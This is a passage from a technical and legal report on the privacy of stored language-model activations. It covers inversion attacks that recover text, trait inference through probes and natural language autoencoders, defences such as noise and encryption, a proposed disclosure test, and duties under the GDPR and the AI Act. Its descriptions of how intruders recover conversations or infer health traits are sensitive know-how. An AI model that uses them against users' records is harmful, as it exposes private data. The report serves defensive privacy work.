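Reconstructing text from stored activations is too slow for reading an entire store but practical for reading one particular person's conversation. Nikolaou and colleagues needed an average of 549 seconds to recover a ten-token prompt from Llama-3.1-8B with one chip. If the time per token stayed the same, a 1,000-token conversation would take about 15 hours. The actual time may be shorter, since Luo and colleagues needed an average of about five seconds to reconstruct an input from one layer's cache of a 1-billion-parameter model, and about two with a shortcut.

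The main difference in a large commercial service is who has the weights. A thief who copies only the activation store of a closed model has none of the access that these experiments assumed, while an employee who can run the model and read the store has all of it.

### Traits that nobody typed

Inferring a trait is easier than recovering a text, as Dong and colleagues point out, so a store can pass every inversion test and still reveal a user's health or religion. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders show how readable this information is. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model. One copy, the verbaliser, describes an activation in a few hundred words, and the other must rebuild the activation from that description alone. Both are rewarded for a close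 match, so the description comes to include whatever helps the second copy rebuild the activation. The trained systems accounted for 60 to 80% of the variation between activations.

Among other things, the descriptions revealed a user's gender or occupation where the context implied it. The researchers note that a language model with the full text would probably do at least as well. The privacy risk is therefore that stored activations can still reveal such details after the provider has deleted the text.

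Some of what stored activations reveal about people may be false. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in other languages. In one case it replied in Russian, and the descriptions showed that it had been treating the user as a Russian speaker even before the word "vodka", the only plausible clue. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They traced the behavior to faulty training data. A stored activation from that conversation would contain a guess about the user's origins that had little basis and that the user never provided.

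The description can be wrong as well. The autoencoder's description of a text about Korean historical records named a specific source that the text didn't mention. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. An investigator who reads "the user is a nurse" in such a description therefore has to check both whether the model represented the user as a nurse and whether the user is one.

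The descriptions also sometimes quote whole sentences from the original. An easily defended proposal is for providers to classify stored descriptions the same way they classify the conversations themselves.

For now, compute limits how widely this tool can be used. It generates about 500 tokens of text for each activation, and the researchers call it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. Someone who wanted to profile all of a provider's users would instead train a probe for the trait they wanted to detect, which takes almost no compute per record.

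### Scores, features, averages and hashes

Most stores will hold derived data, and there is little evidence about what it reveals. None of the inversion experiments above tried to recover text from probe scores, sparse features or hashes, so much of what follows is reasoning that needs testing.

A single two-byte score for a whole conversation has 65,536 possible values, far too few to encode the conversation. The score is still sensitive, because a self-harm score of 0.93 stored beside an account name is a kind of health record, even if the text is deleted, and it may be wrong.

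The risk from storing scores for every token is harder to judge. Identifying one token out of 128,000 takes 17 bits, and ten two-byte scores take up 160 bits. The scores contain much less information than that, because the probes all use the same activation and mostly return values near zero, but counting bits still can't rule out recovering the token. Keeping only the scores for flagged passages would reduce the risk, and a reviewer would lose little.

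Storing 64 sparse features per token leaves still more room for information about the text. An intruder could run the features through the autoencoder's decoder and try to invert the approximate activation that results. An exact search would probably fail because the approximation is too rough. A trained translation model might still work, since the one that Dong and colleagues trained on one version of Llama reached an overlap of 79 on mental-health messages when given activations from another version. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that features tend to capture broader concepts than their written descriptions do. For the laptop question, the features might reveal "bereavement" but not the father or the laptop, and that would still be private information.

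Averaging a conversation's activations into one list destroys the sequence that token-by-token search relies on, but not the content. Słowikowski and Majewski cite earlier work by Morris and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, who recovered text from single vectors that each summarised a whole sentence. The models that produced those vectors were trained specifically to capture meaning, so averaged activations may reveal less. How much they reveal could soon matter in practice, because Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) lists autoencoders for turn-averaged activations among the company's research projects.

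A hash of a log's text lets an auditor confirm that nobody has altered the log. The hash protects the text only if the text is hard to guess, since an intruder can hash a million likely sentences and look for matches. Mixing a secret key into the hash stops anyone without the key from doing this. A hash of an activation is almost useless for either purpose, because a rounding difference in one digit changes the hash completely.

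### What protection costs

Saving one layer instead of all of them cuts storage enormously and does little for privacy. Dong and colleagues tried to recover 479 prompts of up to 63 tokens from different depths of Llama-2-7B, using the weights. Their best exact-match results at each depth were:

| Layer (of 32) | Exact recoveries | Token overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52.6% | 88.2 |
| 8 | 48.2% | 82.6 |
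| 16 | 31.7% | 69.1 |
| 24 | 27.4% | 75.3 |
| 32 | 4.0% | 56.0 |

The decline in the table probably reflects the difficulty of this particular search, not a loss of information in the model, so it isn't evidence that late layers are safe. A year later, researchers recovered 97.5% of short prompts from GPT-2's last layer, and Nikolaou and colleagues found that their search slowed only slightly with depth.

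Dropping tokens should protect privacy more than dropping layers, because a token-by-token search needs an unbroken sequence. If a provider keeps only one activation in 10,000 to check its replays, such a search has almost no data to use, but each stored activation may still reveal the subject of the conversation.

Quantisation, which stores numbers with fewer bits, has performed poorly as a defence. Compressing a model to four bits left Dong and colleagues' recovery rates almost unchanged, and Nikolaou and colleagues found that it more than doubled the distance between the closest prompts. Both teams compressed the model's weights rather than the stored activations, so a provider that relies on compressing activations has to test that separately.

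Added noise works in principle. It has to be fairly strong, because an exact search tolerates small errors. If $\Delta$ is the distance between the two closest candidate activations at a token, the search still finds the right token as long as the noise $e$ satisfies

$$\lVert e\rVert<\frac{\Delta}{2}$$

Dong and colleagues tested how stronger interference affects the model's performance by running the rest of the model on the altered activations and giving it MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%. When they set 70% or more of each activation to zero, the model did little better than guessing, yet the recovered text still scored above 70 out of 100 for similarity to the original. Moderate noise in the model's input pushed the exam score below 40% but barely affected recovery. Noise strong enough to prevent recovery also reduced the exam score to the level of guessing.

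They also tried differential privacy, a formal method in which a number $\varepsilon$ limits how much a record may reveal. Smaller values are stricter, and values much above 10 guarantee very little. At $\varepsilon=5{,}000$, the exam score dropped only mildly and the attack worked as well as before. The survey *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) reports a similar result for activations exchanged during fine-tuning, where an attack remained effective against three defences.

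*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) tested 1,536 noise settings and found none that kept both moderate usefulness and moderate privacy. In the study, an intruder sees one noisy activation and tries to pick out the text behind it from a list of candidates. One design held the intruder's success to 0.1% or less at all 32 combinations of model and layer in the main test, but gave up much of the usefulness.

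The same study tested a defence that failed. On Mistral-7B, noise aimed at particular directions cut the intruder's success rate to 7%, while ordinary noise with a similar loss of usefulness left it at 93 to 95%. But when Bell told the intruder how the defender had distributed the noise, the success rate rose to 100%, because the intruder could give little weight to the noisiest directions.

These measurements may understate how useful altered activations would be in an archive. Both studies judged an altered activation by how well the model could continue from it, which an archive doesn't require. A probe that separates cyberattacks from ordinary programming might tolerate noise that would ruin the model's next sentence, so a provider should measure the loss on its own probes. However, an intruder's probes can detect whatever the provider's probes can still detect in the noisy records, so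 noise might protect the user's exact words but can't conceal the property that the provider kept the records to find.

Encryption has no such trade-off, since the right key restores every number. Luo and colleagues consider it too slow for live key-value caches, which can run to hundreds of gigabytes. They propose KV-Cloak, which scrambles the cache with secret matrices and a fresh shuffle for each block. In their tests, it reduced recovered text to random noise and usually added less than 1% delay. Ordinary encryption is enough for an archive that investigators open a few times a month.

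But encryption protects only against people without the key, and somebody has to decrypt the records to analyse them. Dong and colleagues recommend hardware that keeps data sealed during computation, which reduces this risk. A provider should still check where the cache is stored, because Luo and colleagues report that fast services deliberately keep it outside the sealed area. Putting the keys, the weights and the store under separate control would also help, so protection depends partly on how staff access is managed.

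### A disclosure test

Models, layers and record formats differ too much for a company to rely on any published rate to determine what its stored activations reveal, but it can measure this itself. The following procedure is a proposal based on the methods of these studies.

Testers first write several hundred conversations for fictional users and send them through the live service, so that the records have the same compression, sampling and derived data as real users' records. Each conversation should contain details that a model can't predict, such as an invented surname, a random reference number or an unusual illness. The set should cover the lengths and languages that customers use, and include agent sessions if the service runs agents.

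Another team then tries to recover the details without seeing the originals. It works with the access that a realistic intruder would have, and usually there is more than one such intruder:

- a thief with the store alone
- a thief with the store and any public model from which the company's model descends
- an auditor or contractor who can also submit texts and record the activations
- an employee with the store, the weights and, where the job requires it, the decryption keys

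The team must know which protections the company applies, or it may repeat the mistake of the 7% result. It should also try to recover the planted illnesses without the activations. If a language model can guess 10% of them from general knowledge, a recovery rate of 12% is little evidence that the activations reveal them.

The report should give the share of texts recovered exactly, the share of planted details recovered, and how accurately a new probe can infer the fictional users' traits compared with chance. Averages across all conversations aren't enough, because a low recovery rate can still expose many texts. If a method recovers 5% of texts, an intruder who can check each recovery against the stored activations would get 50,000 confirmed texts from a store of a million.

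Failing to recover any text is also only limited evidence that none can be recovered. If the true recovery rate is $p$ and the team tries to recover $n$ independent texts, the chance of recovering none is $(1-p)^n$. If 300 attempts all fail, the company can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%, which could still mean thousands of readable conversations in a large store.

A sensible default is to give stored activations the same data classification as the conversations they came from, and to lower it only for record types that pass the test against every intruder on the list. The company should write down the highest recovery rate it will accept before it sees the results. Privacy law has its own test for whether a record identifies someone, and a recovery rate is only evidence for that test.

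Attack methods improve quickly, so the company should repeat the test whenever researchers publish a better one, and whenever it changes the model, the layer or the record format. It should keep a sealed copy of the planted records from each earlier format so that testers can try new methods on them. If a new method succeeds, the higher classification has to apply to the records already in the store and its backups.

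## Working out what privacy law requires

A disclosure test measures how much of a conversation somebody can recover from a store, but privacy law applies only if the records relate to an identifiable person. The main law is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also covers providers outside the EU that serve people inside it. The UK has kept its own version since Brexit. No known court ruling or regulator's decision applies either law to activations, so most of the reasoning has to rely on analogies with other coded records, such as IP addresses and numbered comments.

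### Activations as personal data

Under the GDPR, information is personal data if it relates to a human being whom someone has identified or could identify.

The "relating to" part is the easier one. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, faced a similar problem with trained models. In the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the regulators concluded that information can relate to a person even in a format that only machines can read, because software can extract it. They were discussing model parameters, which blend a vast number of texts. Activations look like a simpler case. Those for the laptop question come from one person's message and encode the fact that this person's father has died. (The GDPR leaves data about the dead to national law, so it doesn't protect the father. It would protect a living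 sister whom the user mentioned.)

Under the GDPR's preamble, the second part depends on all the "means reasonably likely to be used" to identify someone, by the holder or another person, given the cost, time and available technology. The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) applied this test in *Breyer* (2016). German government websites had stored visitors' IP addresses, and only the visitors' internet providers knew whose they were. But the government had legal ways to get the names, for example after a cyberattack, so the addresses could be personal data in its hands too.

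For most activation stores, the provider can identify the user without inverting the activations, because the records carry an account number or a conversation ID that leads to one.

It is harder to classify the records of a provider that deletes the text and the account link but keeps the activations and the model's weights. The law could be read to treat these records as personal data, because the provider can reconstruct the text, which may contain a name. It could also be read to exclude methods of identifying someone that take disproportionate effort, and at published speeds a 1,000-token conversation might take 15 hours to reconstruct. Recovering a text also doesn't always identify its writer, since anyone could have typed the laptop question.

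The first reading is safer. If a suitable chip rents for $3 an hour, 15 hours cost $45, a small sum for someone curious about a particular conversation. The law also takes technological progress into account. A provider's staff rule against inversion is not a law, and the CJEU's case law refers to identification that is "prohibited by law". The provider also can't tell which conversations contain names without reading them all.

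### When the records change hands

The same record can be personal data for one holder and anonymous for another. The leading ruling on this is the CJEU's *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025). After a Spanish bank failed, the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency, invited comments from the bank's former shareholders and creditors and sent 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Each comment carried a random code, and only the agency could connect the codes to names. The case arose under the separate data protection law for EU bodies, which the courts interpret in the same way as the GDPR.

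The Court found that the comments were still personal data for the agency. They might not be personal data for Deloitte if it couldn't undo the protection and the protection in fact stopped it from identifying anyone, including by cross-checking with other information. The Court didn't decide whether Deloitte met these conditions. It sent the case back to the lower court, according to the CJEU's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025).

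Suppose a provider sends an outside evaluator one layer of activations from flagged conversations, labelled with random codes, and keeps the text, the key to the codes and the weights. The evaluator can't run the attacks that need the weights, so the records might be anonymous in the evaluator's hands. The argument for anonymity is much weaker if the provider's model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, since researchers have recovered a good deal of text using only the public weights. It is also weaker if the evaluator may submit texts and record the resulting activations, because those pairs are enough to train a translation model.

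EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft that regulators adopted in July, proposes three tests for whether a data set is anonymous. Nobody should be able to isolate one person's record in it, link the record to other data, or infer something about the person. A data set that fails one of these tests needs further analysis, but it doesn't automatically count as personal data. The draft also warns that re-identification is generally more likely to succeed against person-level records with many dimensions and high resolution, a description that largely fits activations. Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) reports that the consultation ran until October 30, so the final text may differ.

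| Holder | Likely status of the records |
|---|---|
| Provider with account links | Personal |
| Provider with weights, but no text or account links | Probably personal; untested |
| Cloud company that stores the records for the provider | Personal, on the EDPB's draft view |
| Independent evaluator without weights, text or key | Possibly anonymous; needs evidence |
| Independent evaluator with the weights | Probably personal if the conversations contain identifying details |

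The row for the cloud company follows from the EDPB's view that anyone who processes data on another's behalf takes on that party's perspective. Otherwise a company could escape the GDPR by outsourcing. *Between Nuance and Caution* (Stalla-Bourdillon, 2025) reports that the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) takes a similar view and that the CJEU declined to examine the point.

Stalla-Bourdillon also reads the ruling as putting the burden of proof on whoever claims that data are anonymous, and criticises the Court for considering only the intended recipient. If an evaluator has poor security, a thief who also has the model's weights might steal the records and be able to read them, even though the evaluator could not.

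A provider still has some duties even if it successfully claims that the records are anonymous. The CJEU held that the agency should have told people about Deloitte when it collected their comments, whether or not the comments were personal data in Deloitte's hands. A provider that collects users' data directly should therefore name outside evaluators, or at least their category, in its privacy notice from the start. If the provider later passes the records to someone who can identify the users, the records are personal data for both the provider and the recipient.

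Since 2025, California's consumer privacy law has stated that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", such as compressed files, encrypted files and AI systems that can output personal information. The list of examples doesn't include activations, but it isn't exhaustive. To treat data as de-identified, a business must also promise publicly not to re-identify anyone and bind the data's recipients by contract.

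### Controllers and processors

The GDPR puts most duties on the controller, who decides why and how to process the data. A processor acts on the controller's instructions and has fewer duties of its own.

The provider of a consumer chatbot is the controller. But when a business customer such as a clinic uses a provider's model to answer patients' messages, the clinic is the controller for that work and the provider is its processor. If the provider's safety team then decides to save one layer of activations whenever a misuse probe fires, the provider has chosen a purpose of its own. The GDPR treats a processor that does this as a controller for that processing.

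The provider could reply that processors have to secure their services anyway, and that the clinic accepted the monitoring in the contract. This is plausible if the records serve only to protect the clinic's service and the clinic has a real say over them, but not if the provider uses them to improve probes for all its customers. The parties' roles depend on what they actually do, whatever the contract records, and no ruling settles where the line falls for model monitoring.

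If the provider is a controller, the clinic is disclosing patients' messages to another controller and needs a lawful basis for that as well. A deployer can also become jointly responsible for stored data that it can't access. In a 2018 ruling cited by the EDPB, the CJEU held that a party that helps set the purposes of processing can be a joint controller without access to the data. A bank that asks its provider to record activations from employees' sessions might be in that position.

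### A lawful basis for safety monitoring

A controller needs one of the six lawful bases in Article 6 of the GDPR. Consent works badly for misuse monitoring, because an attacker would refuse it. Storage isn't necessary to perform the user's contract, since the model can answer without it. No known law requires anyone to keep activations, so the controller can't rely on legal obligation either, which in practice leaves legitimate interests.

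The EDPB's opinion sets out three steps for this basis. The first requires the interest to be lawful, clearly stated, and "real and present", which excludes speculation. The Board gives threat detection as an example of such an interest. But the main engineering argument for keeping activations is that investigators may later think of something new to look for, which sounds speculative. A provider would do better to name the kinds of incident it investigates and explain why scores and text have not been enough.

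The next test is necessity, which many stores of activations will fail. The provider has to show that no less intrusive method would work. A probe can score activations as the model produces them and then discard them, and replaying saved text through the model can often recover them later. A provider with a working replay system will struggle to justify storing activations for ordinary traffic. The case for storage is stronger during an open investigation into a model that the provider is about to retire, or when a model's memory consists of vectors. Replay isn't necessarily less intrusive, though, because it requires somebody to keep users' text.

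In the last step, the provider weighs its interest against the effect on users and what they could reasonably expect. People who have read that a company scans for misuse may still not expect it to store the model's activations from their conversations and search them later. Extra safeguards help, but the EDPB doesn't count measures that the law already requires. Encrypting a store of sensitive conversations is probably already required, while letting users opt out of probe training may count as extra.

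The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lists "recognised" legitimate interests, including detecting and preventing crime, for which a company can skip the balancing step, though it must still show that the processing is necessary. Storing activations for cyberattack alerts fits the list well, but storing them to study why the model flatters its users does not.

### Health data, guesses and suspicions

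Article 9 of the GDPR bans processing data that reveals health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and several other traits, unless an exception applies. Legitimate interests isn't one of the exceptions, so a provider can pass all three steps above and still break the law.

The CJEU reads the Article 9 ban broadly. In 2022 it held that publishing the name of a person's partner could reveal sexual orientation and so fall under the ban. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023) it added that the ban applies whether or not the revealed information is true and whatever the company's aim, and that it covers a mixed data set collected in one block if even one item is sensitive. In 2024 it treated orders for non-prescription medicines as health data, even though customers might have been buying for someone else.

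Under those cases, an activation store from a general chatbot almost certainly contains special-category data. It would also include incorrect inferences, and one about a user's religion could still fall under Article 9.

Under a narrower reading, a sensitive trait encoded among thousands of numbers is not revealed until someone runs a probe or a verbaliser for it. A 2019 CJEU ruling gives this reading some support, because it held search engines responsible for sensitive links only once somebody had asked for their removal. But a search engine indexes pages that others wrote, whereas a provider chooses to record its own model's internals. The narrower reading is arguable for raw activations but weak for stored features or descriptions, in which the trait is already legible. Under either reading, anyone who runs a health probe over stored activations is clearly processing health data.

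Few of the legal exceptions for sensitive data fit stored activations. Explicit consent can cover a willing user but not other people the user mentions, such as a sister. The exception for legal claims covers actual disputes. The exception for substantial public interest needs a specific statute. The UK has a list of such purposes that includes preventing unlawful acts, while in EU countries the position depends on national law. Providers already run the same risk with ordinary chat logs, though each new store of data adds to it. One proposal is to save no activations from services built for medical, religious or political advice without users' explicit consent, and elsewhere to save them only for flagged exchanges.

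Misuse alerts may fall under Article 10 of the GDPR, which lets private companies process data about criminal offences only where a law authorises it. UK law expressly includes alleged offences and can permit processing to prevent unlawful acts. It is untested whether a cyber-misuse score of 0.93 counts as an allegation under the GDPR. A reviewer's note that the user attempted a break-in looks like an allegation, while the score by itself looks more like a prediction about a text.

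Washington State's My Health My Data Act explicitly covers inferences. Its definition of consumer health data includes health information that a company derives from non-health data using algorithms or machine learning, if the company uses it to associate a consumer with a health condition. A feature labelled "diabetes" and stored beside an account number could well qualify.

### Reusing records to train probes

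A provider that collected records for one purpose can't freely use them for another. Under the GDPR, whether the new purpose is compatible with the original one depends on the link between them, the context of collection, the sensitivity of the data, the consequences for people, and the safeguards.

Training a better cyber probe on records from cyber alerts stays close to the original purpose. Using the same records to train a probe that detects loneliness, so that the product can recommend a paid companion, would fail the compatibility test. Many cases fall between these, such as training a probe to detect distress so that the product can offer a helpline. A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* notes that the EDPB left compatibility, special-category data and impact assessments out of its 2024 opinion, so the closest official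 guidance doesn't help with these cases.

The GDPR also presumes that reusing data for scientific research is compatible with the purpose for which they were collected, if there are suitable safeguards. A company could argue that developing probes is research, particularly if it publishes its methods, but a sceptical regulator could answer that it is product engineering. No decision on probes settles the matter, and even a favourable one wouldn't provide the separate exception needed to process health data.

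A provider that wants to train on customers' records should be ready to show that this is necessary because synthetic, purchased or volunteered conversations performed worse. It would also be sensible, though this is only a proposal, to keep a register of the properties that staff may train probes to detect. A probe for a property not yet on the register, such as religion, would then need a legal review before anyone could run it on data already stored.

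### The impact assessment

The GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people, and it lists large-scale processing of special-category data as an example. Regulators' guidance lists nine warning signs, and any two usually mean that an assessment is required. A store of activations from a general chatbot almost certainly needs one, because it shows at least five of the signs: scoring of people, systematic monitoring, sensitive data, large scale and new technology.

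By law, the impact assessment must describe the processing, its necessity and proportionality, the risks, and the measures against them. For an activation store, the description should list the layers, the record types, the share of traffic recorded, and everyone who holds the weights. The necessity section should explain why live scoring and replay aren't enough. The risk section should report the results of the disclosure test for each intruder. If the risk remains high despite the measures, the provider must consult its regulator before it starts recording.

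The provider must review the assessment when the risk changes. Suggested triggers are a new layer, a new recipient, a published inversion method or a probe for a new trait. A change of model should also trigger a review, because it can alter everything the test measured.

### The Digital Omnibus has changed nothing yet

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would have narrowed the definition of personal data. White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* how data that could be used to identify someone would no longer necessarily have counted as personal. The member states rejected that change in the negotiating position they announced on October 21, 2026, and proposed adding standards on pseudonymisation, which means replacing names with codes.

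Council of the EU papers describe a proposed Article 29a, which would move part of the "means reasonably likely" test from the GDPR's preamble into its binding articles. That would make the test more prominent, but it would not obviously change whether activations count as personal data.

A separate proposal, which matters more for safety monitoring, would write legitimate interests into the GDPR as a basis for developing and operating AI systems. The campaign group noyb (2026) argues that this would make processing "in the context of AI" lawful almost automatically. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, describes a more limited change that keeps Article 6 as the legal basis and preserves people's right to object. If the proposal passes, a provider could try to use it to justify storing activations as part of operating an AI system. The member states also want new provisions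 on sensitive data in AI training, which might ease the Article 9 problem for probes.

As of December 5, 2026, the proposed rules are not law, and the current definition and all the duties described here still apply. The European Parliament has to agree its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027, and then negotiate with the member states. A provider that stores activation data according to the proposed rules before they become law would be breaking the current ones.

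### Requests for access, correction and objection

Users can ask for a copy of their data, have it corrected or erased, and object to its use. The provider normally has one month to respond, with up to two more for complex requests. It can act on a request only if it can find the user's records. The search is simple if each activation carries a conversation ID, but harder if such labels have been removed.

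In a 2023 case about a credit agency, the CJEU held that a copy must be a faithful and intelligible reproduction of the data. A file of 8,192 numbers per token is faithful but not intelligible. In a 2025 ruling on automated credit decisions, the Court held that handing over a complex formula doesn't explain a decision. By analogy, a provider should supply the saved text, any probe scores with a plain account of what each one measures, and any stored feature labels or descriptions. It should also say which layers it holds and for what purpose.

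The provider probably doesn't have to run a verbaliser to make the raw numbers readable, though nobody has tested this. The right of access covers data that the controller holds, and a fresh description would be new data, possibly with invented details. One could still argue that the provider must run one because the data has to be intelligible. That argument is stronger if the provider has already deleted the text, because the user would otherwise receive nothing readable.

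The provider may withhold parts whose disclosure would harm others' rights, including trade secrets. Exact scores and thresholds could help an attacker tune the next attempt, so the provider may be justified in giving only a general account of the result, but it wouldn't be justified in withholding everything.

Correction is hard to apply to activations, because an activation can accurately record a model's mistaken guess about a user. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about an exam candidate, the CJEU held that wrong answers in a script don't make the data inaccurate, since the script's purpose is to record what the candidate knew. By the same logic, a provider can refuse to edit activations that it keeps as evidence of what the model computed. But if staff have copied the guess into an account profile as a fact, the provider must correct the profile. It should also attach the user's correction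 to any stored description that repeats the guess.

A user can also object to processing that rests on legitimate interests. The provider must then stop, unless it shows compelling grounds that override the user's interests. An active investigation of an attack could well meet that standard. Probe training usually wouldn't, because the provider has alternatives. The easiest way to comply is therefore an account setting that excludes a user's records from training. While the provider considers the objection, the user can demand that it keep the records without using them.

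### When the provider can't find the person

Under Article 11, a controller does not have to keep identifying details just to answer requests. If it can show that it is unable to identify the person, the rights to access, correction and erasure do not apply unless the person supplies information that makes identification possible.

A user who has saved a conversation can often help the provider find the activations stored from it. If the provider still has the same model, it can run the text through the model again and look for stored activations that match almost exactly. A provider that keeps one layer of flagged exchanges at 8 GB a day would store 240 GB in a month, which software reading 2 GB a second could search in two minutes.

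Whether Article 11 obliges a provider to build such a search is untested. The text supports an obligation, since the user has supplied the missing information. The provider could answer that matching high-dimensional vectors is more than an ordinary search. UK law requires only a "reasonable and proportionate" search in response to an access request. Two minutes of reading is hard to call disproportionate, but a search across petabytes of unlabelled records might be. Stalla-Bourdillon points out that the CJEU also left unclear how being unable to identify someone under Article 11 differs from holding anonymous data. A provider that relies on the Article 11 exception should therefore still secure the store as personal data.

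### Must a probe forget?

Erasing a record from a training set leaves the probe that engineers trained on it. For a linear probe with weights $w$, trained on $n$ examples, removing example $i$ and retraining would change the weights by roughly

$$\Delta w\approx\frac{1}{n}\,H^{-1}(p_i-y_i)\,h_i$$

where $h_i$ is the erased activation, $p_i$ the probe's score for it, $y_i$ its correct label (0 or 1), and $H$ a matrix that describes how sharply the training error curves around its minimum. With 50,000 examples the change is usually tiny. It isn't zero, and its direction depends on the erased activation.

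The EDPB's opinion can help decide whether this trace matters. It treats a model as anonymous if the likelihood of extracting anyone's personal data from it, or of obtaining such data through queries, is insignificant. The Board expects most models to need a thorough check. A linear probe trained on tens of thousands of conversations and returning a single score has a good chance of passing. If it passes, it holds no personal data and can stay as it is. A detector that compares new activations with a bank of saved examples stores the original records, so the provider must remove the erased ones from the bank. A probe with 350,000 parameters trained on 200 conversations would need testing.

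On a stricter reading, erasure would be incomplete until the provider retrains the probe, because the user's data still shape its decisions. The GDPR's text gives this reading little support if the original training was lawful, because erasure concerns data that the controller still holds. The provider faces more risk if it collected the data unlawfully. EU regulators can order a controller to erase data, and in 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo company Everalbum delete models built on improperly obtained pictures.

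Retraining after every request can itself expose the person. Someone who knows $H$ and has the versions from before and after retraining could subtract their weights to work out the direction of the erased activation. A better arrangement, proposed here, is to remove erased records from the training set at once, retrain on a fixed schedule so that many removals take effect together, and then delete the old version.

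### A deletion request after 20 days

On March 1 a user in Ireland asks a chatbot how dangerous a double dose of her epilepsy medicine would be. She adds that her brother takes the same drug. A self-harm probe scores the message at 0.93, and the system saves the text, one layer of activations, the scores and a verbaliser's description: "user may be considering an overdose". On March 4 a reviewer concludes that she took two tablets by mistake and is worried. The provider sends a coded copy to an outside evaluator and adds the conversation to the training set for its next probe. On March 21 she asks the provider to delete everything.

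The provider has until April 21 to respond, but it must erase the records "without undue delay". Even if its policy would have deleted them on March 31 anyway, that does not justify delaying her request. Logging in to her account should be enough to confirm her identity.

She has at least two grounds for erasure. The records are no longer necessary, because the review ended on March 4. Her request also amounts to an objection, and the provider has no compelling reason to keep processing her data now that it has closed the case as a false alarm. The safety team will probably want to keep the conversation, since false alarms are especially useful for training. But the conversation reveals information about her health and her brother's, and no exception to Article 9 obviously covers keeping it for that purpose. The team can instead write a fictional conversation with the same features and train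 on that.

| Record | What the provider should do |
|---|---|
| Text, activations, scores, description, reviewer's note | Erase |
| Training-set entry | Erase before the next training run |
| Probe already trained on it | Keep if testing finds no extractable personal data; untested in law |
| Evaluator's copy | Tell the evaluator to erase it, unless this is impossible or disproportionate |
| Backups | Block any use and let the normal cycle overwrite them |
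| Record of her request | Keep the minimum needed to prove compliance |

The provider's duty to tell the evaluator about the erasure is best judged from the provider's position, where the data were personal. This would apply even if the coded activations are anonymous to the evaluator, as the evaluator may argue. This reading extends the Court's reasoning about privacy notices and is also untested. The GDPR has no express exception for backups, but the ICO accepts a delay in erasing them if the company puts the data "beyond use" in the meantime.

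The result would be different if the reviewer had called an ambulance and the family had since complained about the provider's response. The provider could then keep what it needs to defend a legal claim, block every other use of it, and erase the rest. A general worry that somebody might sue one day probably isn't enough to justify keeping data.

In California, the provider would have 45 days to respond to a deletion request and could keep information that is reasonably necessary for security. That exception fits data about a cyberattack much better than data about a double dose. Washington's health-data law also allows 45 days, but it requires the company to notify everyone with whom it shared the data. The company has up to six months to delete the data from backups.

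In its answer to the user, the provider should list what it erased and anything it kept, explain why it kept it, and tell her that she can complain to the Irish regulator or go to court. If the answer mentions only "your chat history", she has no way of knowing that the activations existed.

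## Setting retention periods and freezing records after an incident

Most records are deleted automatically when their retention period ends, rather than at a user's request. In the EU, the AI Act sets a minimum period for some logs, while the GDPR forbids keeping personal data for longer than the purpose requires. After an incident, the provider must also be able to pause deletion, often before anyone knows which records matter.

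### The six-month minimum

Most duties in the EU's 2024 AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, which usually don't include general chatbots. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as ranking job applicants or deciding who gets a loan (Annex III). Others are high-risk because they are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices (Annex I).

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)", as quoted from the European Commission's *Article 12* page. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the relevant events are those that help to identify risks or substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale, and watch it in operation. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article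 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, as appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* explains. Each company is responsible only for logs under its own control. The minimum does not apply where other law provides otherwise, particularly data protection law, according to the text of Article 19 reproduced by the Future of Life Institute.

These duties have not started yet. The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation of July 8, 2026, postponed them but left the logging articles unchanged. It is already law, unlike the proposed GDPR amendments that share the Omnibus name. The high-risk rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from August 2, 2028 to the products in Annex I, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. A system already on the market when the rules start to apply to it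 stays exempt until its design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The Commission may relax Articles 12 and 19 for regulated products where sector rules protect people equally well.

### Whether an activation is a log entry

The answer greatly affects how much storage is needed. If all of the example provider's billion tokens a day came from high-risk systems, six months of token IDs would take about 0.7 TB, while activations from one layer over the same period would take 3,000 TB.

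The Act doesn't define "event". A probe alert fits the word well because it happens at a particular moment and helps somebody identify a risk, but the model computes activations for every token, whether or not anything notable occurs, so they fit it badly. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) indirectly supports a reading that excludes activations, because it treats serving logs and activations in chip memory as separate kinds of evidence and describes the Act as applying to the logs. The Act also requires only traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, which saved text and a working copy of the model will usually provide.

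The wider reading becomes more plausible if a provider's logging software writes activations into the same record as the text. A regulator could then argue that the six-month minimum covers the whole record, and the provider could reply that data protection law requires it to delete the activations sooner. We propose that providers avoid this dispute by storing activations separately and stating in their technical documentation which files are the Article 12 log. A technical standard could settle the question, but the European standards bodies missed two deadlines and by October 2026 had published only one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management.

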